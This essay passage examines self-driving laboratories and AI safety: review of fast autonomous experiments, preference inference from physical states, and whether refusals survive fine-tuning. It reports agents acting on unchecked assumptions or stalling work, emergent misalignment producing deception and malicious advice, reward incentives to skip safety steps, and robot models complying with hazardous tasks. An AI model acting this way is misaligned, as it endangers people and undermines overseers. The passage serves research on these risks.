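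Bai and colleagues admit something similar about their own system, whose agents read documents and run code so fast that continuous human inspection is impractical. During development, some agents acted on assumptions they should have checked with someone, while others were so cautious that they held up the work. People also had to step in when agents kept disagreeing with one another.

Speed doesn't explain every gap in review, though. Ginkgo's protein project ran 580 plates in six months, or about three a day. A biologist could have read three plate designs in a morning and would probably have noticed one that contained little but sugar. Reading all 200 or so of the day's recipes, at two minutes each, would have taken six to seven hours, so a person assigned to the job could have checked every plate and perhaps every recipe.

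AI already puts pressure on scientists' time in another way. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research.

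The survey covers AI in science generally and relies on scientists' own estimates, but it suggests that ideas are arriving faster than laboratories can test them. Self-driving laboratories could clear that backlog, but the results would then pile up unread. The survey also casts some doubt on the hope that automation will free people to review more carefully, since these scientists mostly used the time they saved to do more research.

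One reply is to rely more on limits and less on review. Some materials processes heat a sample past 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a human supervisor to intervene. *Safe-SDL* proposes building protection into the equipment, which works at any speed but covers only the dangers its designers anticipated.

Another approach is to have people review plans instead of actions. Osprey, one of the systems that *Safe-SDL* describes, shows a person the full plan, with its safety assessment, before any hardware moves. One approval can then cover hundreds of commands, which saves a lot of time, provided the reviewer reads the plan properly. *Safe-SDL* warns that operators who must watch too much information gradually stop noticing problems.

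Bai and colleagues would have the system bring people only the difficult cases, with the assumptions and conflicting evidence behind each decision. Scientists already ration their attention in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that academics using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. But those scientists chose which outputs to follow up on, whereas in a self-building laboratory the system would choose, and it can't report a problem it hasn't detected. Some of the Toronto equipment failed without producing an error message, so the agent couldn't detect the failure.

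People could also read a random sample, which doesn't depend on the system's judgement. This works well for measuring common mistakes but poorly for catching rare ones. A reviewer who read a random tenth of Ginkgo's 480 plates would have had a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two bad ones.

The workshop panel favoured combining automation with human judgement, and wanted laboratories to record what experienced scientists know before machines take over their work. It also warned that automating too quickly could introduce systematic errors, which skew results in the same direction every time.

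Speed can be a problem for goals too, although they seem safer from it because a goal set once applies to every later experiment. People often learn what a goal leaves out by looking at the results. In the invented alloy laboratory, nobody thought to penalise beryllium until users received a toxic alloy and complained. If fewer people look at what a laboratory makes, a mistake like that will last longer, and a faster laboratory will repeat it more often before anyone objects.

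## What a model can learn about people from physical data

These four views differ on five questions. What does physical data reveal about people? Does a model keep the values it learned from text once it trains on measurements? Can an AI game a reward that comes from an instrument? Does contact with reality correct an AI's errors? Can people audit data that nobody has read?

Physical data matters most as a source of information about people for a model that learns from measurements alone, since a model that started with human writing already has another source. Byrnes thinks a measurement-only model could learn a lot about people without caring about them, and Kumar and Garrabrant hope it would learn very little about them. How much it would learn depends partly on how much information people's surroundings contain about them.

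### Preferences in the state of a room

You can infer something about what people want from how they arrange things. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses the example of a house of cards. You know without being told that you shouldn't knock it down, because someone must have stacked the cards and wouldn't have gone to the trouble without caring about the result.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The shortest route goes through the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for a while and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

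To use this clue, the robot needs a model of how Alice behaves. Shah and colleagues assume that she usually does what is best for her but sometimes slips. In a simplified form:

probability of a route ∝ e^(value of the route to Alice)

Suppose she can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which breaks the vase (the numbers are invented). If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time. If a broken vase costs her 4.6 points, she takes the safe route 99% of the time, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−4.6) is about 0.99. The robot starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance. If the vase has survived one crossing, the chance that she cares rises to

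0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.5) = 66%

After five crossings it is 97%, and after ten it is 99.9%.

The robot doesn't see any of these crossings. It sees the room once, and has to consider everything that could have happened beforehand:

probability of the room as it is, given Alice's preferences = sum of the probabilities, given those preferences, of every history that ends with the room like this

The algorithm searches for the preferences that best explain the room. The room's carpets reveal very little about Alice's preferences because they look the same whether or not she likes walking on them.

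In five small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler ways of avoiding damage. One penalises any change to the robot's surroundings, and the other penalises changes that put future states out of reach. The table covers the harder version of the battery test.

| Situation | What the robot should do | Penalise any change | Penalise lost options | Infer preferences |
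|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to the door | Walk around it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train | Leave it running | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple trees and a basket with two apples, but no instructions | Pick apples | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that will soon need a battery | Put one in | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase that was never on Alice's way | Walk around it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

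The apple test is the most impressive because the robot works out a task that nobody gave it, whereas a penalty can only discourage a robot from doing things.

If Alice never had a reason to go near the second vase, it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. Seeing it intact therefore leaves the robot's estimate that she cares at 50%, and the robot walks through the vase. Oddly, the robot does better when it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers histories in which she passed the vase and spared it. So the method finds only preferences that people could easily have violated.

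The robot also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been there. If its estimate is a hundred steps and the basket holds only two apples, it infers that she doesn't much want apples.

People want some things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that the algorithm wouldn't learn that people want oxygen in the air, because nobody put it there. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

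Carbon dioxide could be more misleading than oxygen, because people really have raised its level. In the battery test, the robot saw that a battery was missing and the train was running. It concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, since using something up looks a lot like wanting to be rid of it. An AI that interpreted atmospheric data in the same way might conclude that people like carbon dioxide. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know that people burn fuel for heat and electricity and that the gas is a by-product.

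These were proof-of-concept tests with generous assumptions. The robot already knew how its world worked, and the researchers had chosen by hand the features it should consider, such as the number of broken vases. A system that starts from raw sensor readings would have to learn the concept of a vase.

Even so, the idea applies to laboratories. Suppose the invented alloy laboratory from earlier grinds beryllium inside a sealed box with its own air filter. The box was expensive and doesn't make the alloys stronger, so somebody must have had another reason for it. An AI that knew enough about dust and lungs could probably guess, without reading any text, that the box is there to keep people from inhaling beryllium.

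Guessing the reason wouldn't make the AI keep the box closed. Shah and colleagues' robot avoids the vase because they add what it has inferred to its reward:

final reward = inferred preferences + *λ* × instructions

The number *λ* sets how much the instructions count. Without this step, the robot would know a fact about Alice but have no reason to act on it, which is Byrnes's point about Ahmed and the ice cream. The two parts of the reward can conflict, because the inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are and an instruction usually requires changing something.

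### Telling what people want from what they get wrong

The calculation about the vase assumed that Alice is fairly good at getting what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that watching her can't establish this. The paper models a person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and several combinations of reward function and planner fit them perfectly.

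| Explanation of Alice | Reward for sparing the vase | Reward for breaking it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Always takes the highest reward |
| Perversely perfect planner | −1 | 0 | Always takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Spares the vase whatever the rewards are |

A robot that wants to help Alice should protect the vase if the first row is right and smash it if the second is. Watching her for longer won't show which row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything she will ever do, and the three explanations still fit equally well. Whatever the robot does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

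The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't help rule out the perverse explanation, even though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. This holds at least when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. You can turn any sensible account of Alice into its opposite with two minus signs, one in front of what she wants and one in front of how she chooses, and this adds almost nothing to the length. The three explanations in the table are also about as short as possible, because each is little more than a description of what Alice does.

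A realistic explanation would be longer, because it would have to include her mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full account of those people would specify how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone looking for the shortest explanation would therefore tend to pass over the realistic one. This last step has been argued but not proved, since nobody has formally defined "realistic". But it is a warning for designs such as Bengio's Scientist AI, which gives shorter theories more weight.

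People solve this problem every day. If a friend trips and breaks a vase, hardly anyone concludes that she hated it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what a mistake looks like. These assumptions can't come from observation alone, just as an "ought" can't come from an "is". Shah and colleagues gave their robot such an assumption when they wrote the formula for Alice's choices. If the formula had instead assumed that she tends to act against her own preferences, an intact vase would be evidence that she wanted it broken.

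More kinds of physical data might help narrow down what a person wants, though perhaps less than one would hope. Evolutionary evidence can't rule out the perverse Alice, because she behaves exactly like the ordinary one and would leave just as many descendants. Brain recordings are more promising, since the proof covers only behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which brain signals count as wanting something.

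The result also applies to human writing, because writing is a form of behaviour. The sentence "I didn't mean to break it" is useful only to a reader who assumes people usually mean what they say. But writing is full of judgements about what people wanted and who made a mistake. A language model that learns to reproduce those judgements also learns many of the assumptions behind them, whereas the designers of a model trained only on measurements would have to supply the assumptions themselves.

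### Whether different models form the same concepts

Shah and colleagues also gave their robot the concept of a broken vase. A measurement-only model would have to form its own concepts, and people could work with it much more easily if those concepts resembled human ones. Some alignment researchers hope they will, because they think the world contains "natural abstractions", ways of dividing things up so useful that almost any capable learner will find them. A tree, for example, is a convenient unit for anyone trying to predict what happens in a forest.

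Researchers can test part of this by comparing models. A model turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar numbers. Two models may use different numbers and still group the same inputs together.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. On this account, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover that world. They argue that models converge because few representations are good for many tasks, larger models are more likely to find those representations, and neural networks tend towards simple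 solutions.

Huh and colleagues measured how closely vision models and language models agree, using photographs paired with captions. For each pair, they found the ten other photographs that a vision model places closest to the photograph, and the ten other captions that a language model places closest to the caption. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that match, so four matches out of ten gives 0.4. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches out of ten. The researchers left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more alike.

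Two 2026 studies narrowed the claim considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some measures of similarity give higher scores when models represent each input with a longer list of numbers. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the photographs, then counted only the similarity above the level in the shuffled data.

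After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Better language models seem to match vision models more closely in which things they represent as near each other, but there is little sign that the overall arrangements match.

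*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision and language models still pick the same nearest neighbours when they have far more data to choose from. Earlier studies had used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were often not very near. With 15 million pairs, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. For a photograph of a car, a vision model may reasonably pick another car at the same angle, while a language model may reasonably pick a caption about the same make of car.

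Agreement between vision and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues looked at the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Richer captions increased agreement, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Captions are a noisy way to compare models because two people may describe the same picture differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for this noise changes which models rank highest, so some details of this debate may still change.

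*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. In the alloy laboratory, technicians wear gloves to handle the materials that harm people. A model trained on the laboratory's data might have a representation that fits "harmful" and "handled with gloves" equally well, and nobody would know which it had learned until a technician handled a harmful material without gloves.

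### Models of matter and galaxies

People choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption. Scientific models are closer to a system that learns from instruments. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of letters and others as the positions of its atoms in space.

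The better these models were at predicting a material's energy, the more their representations resembled those of the best model. Models that used strings matched models that used atomic positions more closely than language models had matched vision models in earlier work. Even general language models had representations similar to those of specialised chemistry models when they received the same strings. This is decent evidence that the structure of matter leads models to similar representations, although many of them learned from simulations rather than laboratory measurements.

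The pattern changed when the researchers tested models of materials on large molecules unlike those in most of their training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information, because they all lacked the same things. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Astronomy offers a cleaner test, because several telescopes observe the same galaxies and astronomers have independent estimates of their properties. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday images, by showing them galaxies and checking how well a simple formula could recover each galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation from the models' representations. Larger models generally did better (the rank correlation with size was 0.59 for images from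 the Subaru telescope and 0.51 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope). Models that recovered these properties better also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours in their representations, but not about the overall arrangement, as Gröger and colleagues would predict.

The shared structure has practical uses. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations from 22 models, and the combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures.

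But two representations can be similar without being interchangeable. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) analysed 36 models and found significant agreement about neighbours in all 139 comparisons between sky surveys. They then fitted a formula to predict redshift, a measure of how much a galaxy's light has stretched on its way here, from the representations of one survey's images. They applied this formula to the representations of the other survey's images of the same galaxies.

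*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Within a survey, the predictions had a mean *R*² of 0.503. Across surveys, every *R*² was negative, and the median was −1.43.

Two maps of a town can show this problem. Both put the same houses next to each other, but one has north at the top and the other has east. A rule that houses higher up the page cost more may work well on the first map and badly on the second. Both maps are accurate, and a new rule fitted to the second might work well. Duraphe and colleagues made their test strict by not allowing this refitting, and they point to other work in which some retraining made models transfer better between surveys.

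Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's representations that tracks whether people are getting hurt, and they want to find the same thing in a model trained on a laboratory's sensors. Judging by the galaxy results, they couldn't just reuse the language model's formula. They would have to fit it again using examples that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, which would bring human judgement back into a system that was meant to work without it.

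None of these studies, which dealt with subjects such as crystals and galaxies, looked for concepts related to people's interests. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge on information that one of them never received, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also think that systems built for a single purpose may not converge, and most models that learn only from measurements have so far been built for a single purpose.

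### Human concepts in a chess program

Some researchers suspected that people can make sense of neural networks only because the networks learn from human data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, is a good test because it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without data from human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players use. Older chess programs contain formulas for many of these, such as how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers could therefore calculate the value of a concept in any position. They then tried to predict that value from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, using a simple formula called a linear probe:

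predicted value of the concept = weighted sum of the activity in one layer + a constant

If the probe works better on a layer inside the network than on the raw board position, the network must have computed something related to the concept. McGrath and colleagues found this for many human concepts. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later. A second training run produced a very similar sequence. However, AlphaZero's choice of opening moves didn't develop in the same order as human play had.

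The match was incomplete, since the probes couldn't fully reconstruct the concepts. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the network. AlphaZero might contain everything needed to calculate king safety but still choose its moves on some other basis that usually gives the same result.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for things AlphaZero had learned that people hadn't. They searched its network for patterns that would explain its plans. They kept those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that another AI could learn and use to choose better moves. Then they made chess puzzles from these patterns and gave them to four top grandmasters.

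In one chess position, most players would capture a piece with the rook and keep attacking near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's choices in positions like this, all four grandmasters in the study got better at finding its moves.

The study is encouraging, but it taught people only patterns that the other AI had been able to learn. It shows that people can learn some of what such a system discovers, but doesn't show that they can learn most of it. The students were also four of the best chess players alive, whereas operators of an automated laboratory would probably want to understand it without having comparable expertise in chemistry.

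The AlphaZero studies needed special tools because the program doesn't produce explanations in words. A language model learns from text to reason in human language, which helps people follow what it is doing.

These two studies are good evidence that a system can reach human ideas without human examples, as long as the ideas help with its task. King safety is useful to AlphaZero because a player with an exposed king tends to lose. Nothing in AlphaZero's training would lead it to represent whether its opponent is enjoying the game or wanted to play, because neither affects the result.

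A system with instruments would have more evidence about people than one that saw only a chessboard. Some of what makes people's lives go well or badly is physical, and sensors can detect injuries and measure heart rates and stress hormones. If a technician in an alloy laboratory got sick after breathing beryllium dust, the right sensors would detect the illness. An AI might learn to predict it very accurately, particularly if sick technicians made fewer alloys.

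Consent is much harder to measure. A blood sample gives the same readings whether the patient agreed to it or not. A microphone in the room might record the patient saying yes, but a model would have to understand human language to know what that meant, and to know that it doesn't count if someone has threatened the patient.

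## Whether values learned from text survive training on measurements

A language model that trains further on measurements, as Periodic's Neon did, may not keep what it learned from human writing and ratings. If Kimi K2.6, the model Neon started from, refuses a dangerous request, Neon may no longer refuse it, depending on how the extra training changed its parameters.

### How new training weakens old behaviour

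Developers call further training on a narrower body of data fine-tuning. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces error on the new data:

new parameters = old parameters − *η* × *g*_new

Here *η* is a small step size, and *g*_new lists how fast the error on the new data rises as each parameter increases. The old behaviour doesn't appear in the formula, so any change to it is a side effect:

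change in error on the old behaviour ≈ −*η* × (*g*_old · *g*_new)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, with *g*_new = (3, 1), *g*_old = (−2, 1) and *η* = 0.01. One step lowers the error on the new data by about 0.10 and raises the error on the old behaviour by about 0.05. If *g*_old were (−1, 3), the products would cancel and the old behaviour would barely change.

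Measurements of alloy strength contain no requests that a model should refuse, so training on them does not correct the model if its refusals weaken. Researchers call the severe loss of previously learned behavior catastrophic forgetting.

Refusals seem particularly easy to lose. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change to the model might turn "I can't" into "Sure", and the rest of the answer would follow from that. Another is that models revert towards what they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data. If that is right, training on measurements would weaken what the model learned in post-training well before it affected what the model learned from ordinary writing.

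### Harmless data and lost refusals

The best-known evidence is three years old and concerns outdated models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave two chatbots 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful replies, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training Llama-2 on questions and answers about images raised its share from 0% to 18.8%.

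Every example in these collections shows a model doing what someone asked, so they may teach obedience as well as erode refusals. Sensor readings contain no such examples. But *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two small models, Llama-2 and Mistral, also became easier to talk into harmful answers after training on maths problems, code or judgements of whether a sentence is positive. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to damage safety most. Laboratory data is mostly lists and numbers, which is a little worrying, although a list in a chatbot's training data isn't the same as an instrument log.

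The closest evidence on science models also comes from text. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) notes that researchers have seen safety behaviour weaken when developers adapt models to biomedicine, finance and law.

Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's safety behaviour less than fine-tuning on examples does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that training on rewards a computer can verify improved models' reasoning without weakening their safety behaviour. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers it already gives. This is encouraging for laboratories such as Periodic, which uses reinforcement learning on its experimental results.

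A model solving maths problems, though, has little to gain from harming anyone. In the invented alloy laboratory, skipping a slow ventilation step could produce more alloys per day and so more reward. A model could then lose its caution because carelessness earns more reward, which is a different problem from forgetting. Learning to cheat on a reward can also lead to wider misbehaviour.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

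A model that has lost its refusals does what bad users ask. Fine-tuning can also make a model treat ordinary users badly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming.

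The experiment's controls are its most useful part for thinking about instruments. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the requests said it was for teaching. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and what the examples implied about the programmer's intentions seems to have mattered.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training can cause general misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations: the training strengthens a bad character already latent in the model, the model picks up the intent that the data implies, or something about the training process itself causes the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but that general misbehaviour is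 a more stable and efficient solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which answers will get worse.

In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. This is a good reason to distrust confident guesses about how training on instrument data will affect a model's values, including the guess that it will have no effect.

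Readings of silver films contain no information about anyone's intentions, so they seem unlikely to have this effect. Records of how people and machines ran a laboratory are riskier. If the alloy laboratory's best results came from runs in which someone had switched off the dust alarm to avoid interruptions, a model trained to imitate those runs might learn only to switch off that alarm, or it might become generally more willing to put results ahead of people. In the code experiment, a stated purpose was enough to prevent the damage. But if the alarm was faulty and the room was empty, a raw log wouldn't record that, so poor provenance could affect a model's conduct as well as its accuracy.

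### What pretraining leaves behind

If fine-tuning can undo post-training so easily, developers could teach good conduct earlier. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text) each, varying only what the text said about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems behaving well or badly.

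They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two choices. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to either its developers' goals or its own. Some scenarios had no matching documents, which tests whether the lesson carries over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

| What the pretraining text said about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
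|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When they were also told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with the usual mixture. Oddly, the model with the bad stories also ended up better than the one with the usual mixture, so models don't simply take on the behavior they read about.

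Tice and colleagues also tested whether the difference would survive more training. They trained the finished models on about 1.9 million more conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the models' rates of bad choices stayed roughly the same. This is the best evidence that something learned from text can outlast a lot of technical training. But the test was fairly mild, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during pretraining. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a laboratory.

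The protection failed against narrowly harmful data. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four developed emergent misalignment. One model, trained on the good stories and then on the financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. This suggests that the content of the later data matters more than its quantity.

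### Robot models that lose their language

Robots offer the closest physical comparison. To build a vision-language-action model, developers take a model that has learned from images and text and train it on recordings of robots at work. The recordings contain camera images, written instructions and the movements that people guided the robot through. People chose these actions, unlike in a self-driving laboratory, but the new training still teaches the model to produce movements instead of sentences.

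The damage to language can be drastic. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a robot model called OpenVLA with the model it came from on twelve tests of understanding images and text. OpenVLA scored zero on ten, including one about text in photographs on which the original had scored 42.5. It may have scored zero partly because it had stopped producing sentences, so the results don't prove that it had lost all the underlying knowledge. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an earlier case of "spurious forgetting", in which a model could no longer describe the scene it was manipulating, and says there is little evidence on whether web knowledge survives.

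*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It argues that pretrained robot models retain what they know as they learn one task after another. But keeping an old robot skill while learning a new one is easier than keeping a conversational skill while learning a robot skill, because two robot skills have more in common.

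These tests measure abilities, and a model can understand a photograph without giving any weight to the safety of the people in it. But a model still needs abilities to act on its values. For example, a robot that no longer recognises a bottle of bleach can't refuse to pour it into ammonia.

### Refusing in words and refusing in action

Refusals may not carry over to physical work, even without any new training. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but 19% of the time when they saw the scene through cameras and moved a simulated robot's grippers. Naming the objects for them made no difference, and six of the models refused at a similar rate when controlling a real robot.

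GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. In the 174 runs where models complied with the burner task, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in writing. The reverse occasionally happened, as when two Claude models wrote instructions for stabbing a baby doll but mostly refused to stab it with the real robot.

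The exact percentages don't mean much because there were only five tasks, each worded one way. But the drop is large, and forgetting can't explain it because the parameters never changed. Researchers who study forgetting by comparing a chatbot's written refusals with a trained robot's actions will therefore blame the training for a gap that existed before it.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained four robot models only on safe demonstrations. As training proceeded, they tested the models on matched pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that needed nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. This shows that learning a skill from safe examples doesn't teach a robot when not to use it. It doesn't show that the models lost a refusal they once had, since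 the early versions could hardly do either kind of task.

A model may still recognise harm after it has stopped acting on that knowledge. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This is Byrnes's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it, applied to a model that learned from text. Showing that a laboratory model can recognise a hazard would therefore be weak evidence that it will avoid one.

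### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to mix some of the old material into the new training. In the formula above, this adds a second push that does depend on the old behaviour. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that adding safety examples reduces the damage. In practice, it often repairs only part of it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the worst answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests.

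Another method protects the language part of the network. Many robot models have a separate component, the action expert, that produces smooth movements. It starts with random parameters, and its early mistakes send disruptive corrections back into the language part. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) blocked those corrections in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. The language part still learned about movement from a coarser version of the movements written as symbols, alongside ordinary images and text. A robot trained without the protection picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin. The protection helped robots follow instructions better, but required about 20% more computation per training step.

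Driess and colleagues also tried freezing the language part completely. This preserved everything it had learned, but the robot failed because nothing in that earlier training had prepared it to control an arm. A laboratory might have the same problem, because the parameters that store what a model has learned about people may be ones that must change for it to learn to interpret data from its instruments.

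Hancock and colleagues made the new data more like the old by rewriting robot movements as plain sentences, such as an instruction to move forward by a few centimetres. They trained only a small set of added parameters. Their model kept more than 85% of the original's performance on questions about images, and a version that used arbitrary symbols for the movements kept about as much. But when asked to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, the version with symbols succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with sentences. So a model can still use its knowledge to answer questions without applying it to a robot's actions. Instrument readings are easy enough to write as sentences, which makes this method attractive for laboratories.

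Developers can also repair a model after the damage. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, subtracted the original model's parameters from the robot model's and split the difference into many separate components. They then chose how much of each to keep:

merged model = original model + sum of (*α* × component)

Each component has its own *α* between 0 and 1. Setting every *α* to 0 gives the original model, and setting every *α* to 1 gives the robot model.

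| Model | Accuracy on questions about images | Success on one set of robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 0% |
| After robot training | 8.2% | 88.0% |
| Merged, one *α* per layer | 38.2% | 6.2% |
| Merged, one *α* per component | 48.7% | 89.3% |

The robot model fell to 8.2% even though it had trained on ordinary images and text alongside its robot data, so mixing in old material doesn't guarantee that a model will keep what it learned earlier. The merge recovered most of what the model had lost and barely reduced its robot skills. But Aissi and colleagues chose each *α* by checking image descriptions and robot movements. Anyone merging a laboratory model would also need to check its refusals and judgements, because the merge might otherwise restore its fluency without changing its conduct.

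Retraining on safety afterwards can also work well. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with models that answer by pointing to an object in an image. Retraining raised their refusals of harmful requests from 4.9% to 68.9% on a safety test from a field the training hadn't covered. The original model refused 45.7% of the time when it answered the same test in words.

Such repairs can be superficial. Chen and colleagues found that robots trained with examples of refusal relied on surface patterns when safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a robot that wouldn't start a forbidden task might still finish it if it took over partway through. They reduced completions to 1.3% by teaching the robot to hold still at intermediate stages. Laboratories will face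 the same difficulty, since an experiment can become dangerous partway through, and stopping suddenly can also be dangerous.

### A test of values before and after

No one appears to have published a comparison of a model's values before and after training on instrument data. Developers have reported how well ether0 and Neon do chemistry and interpret X-rays, but they don't appear to have published this comparison for either model. It wouldn't be especially hard to make.

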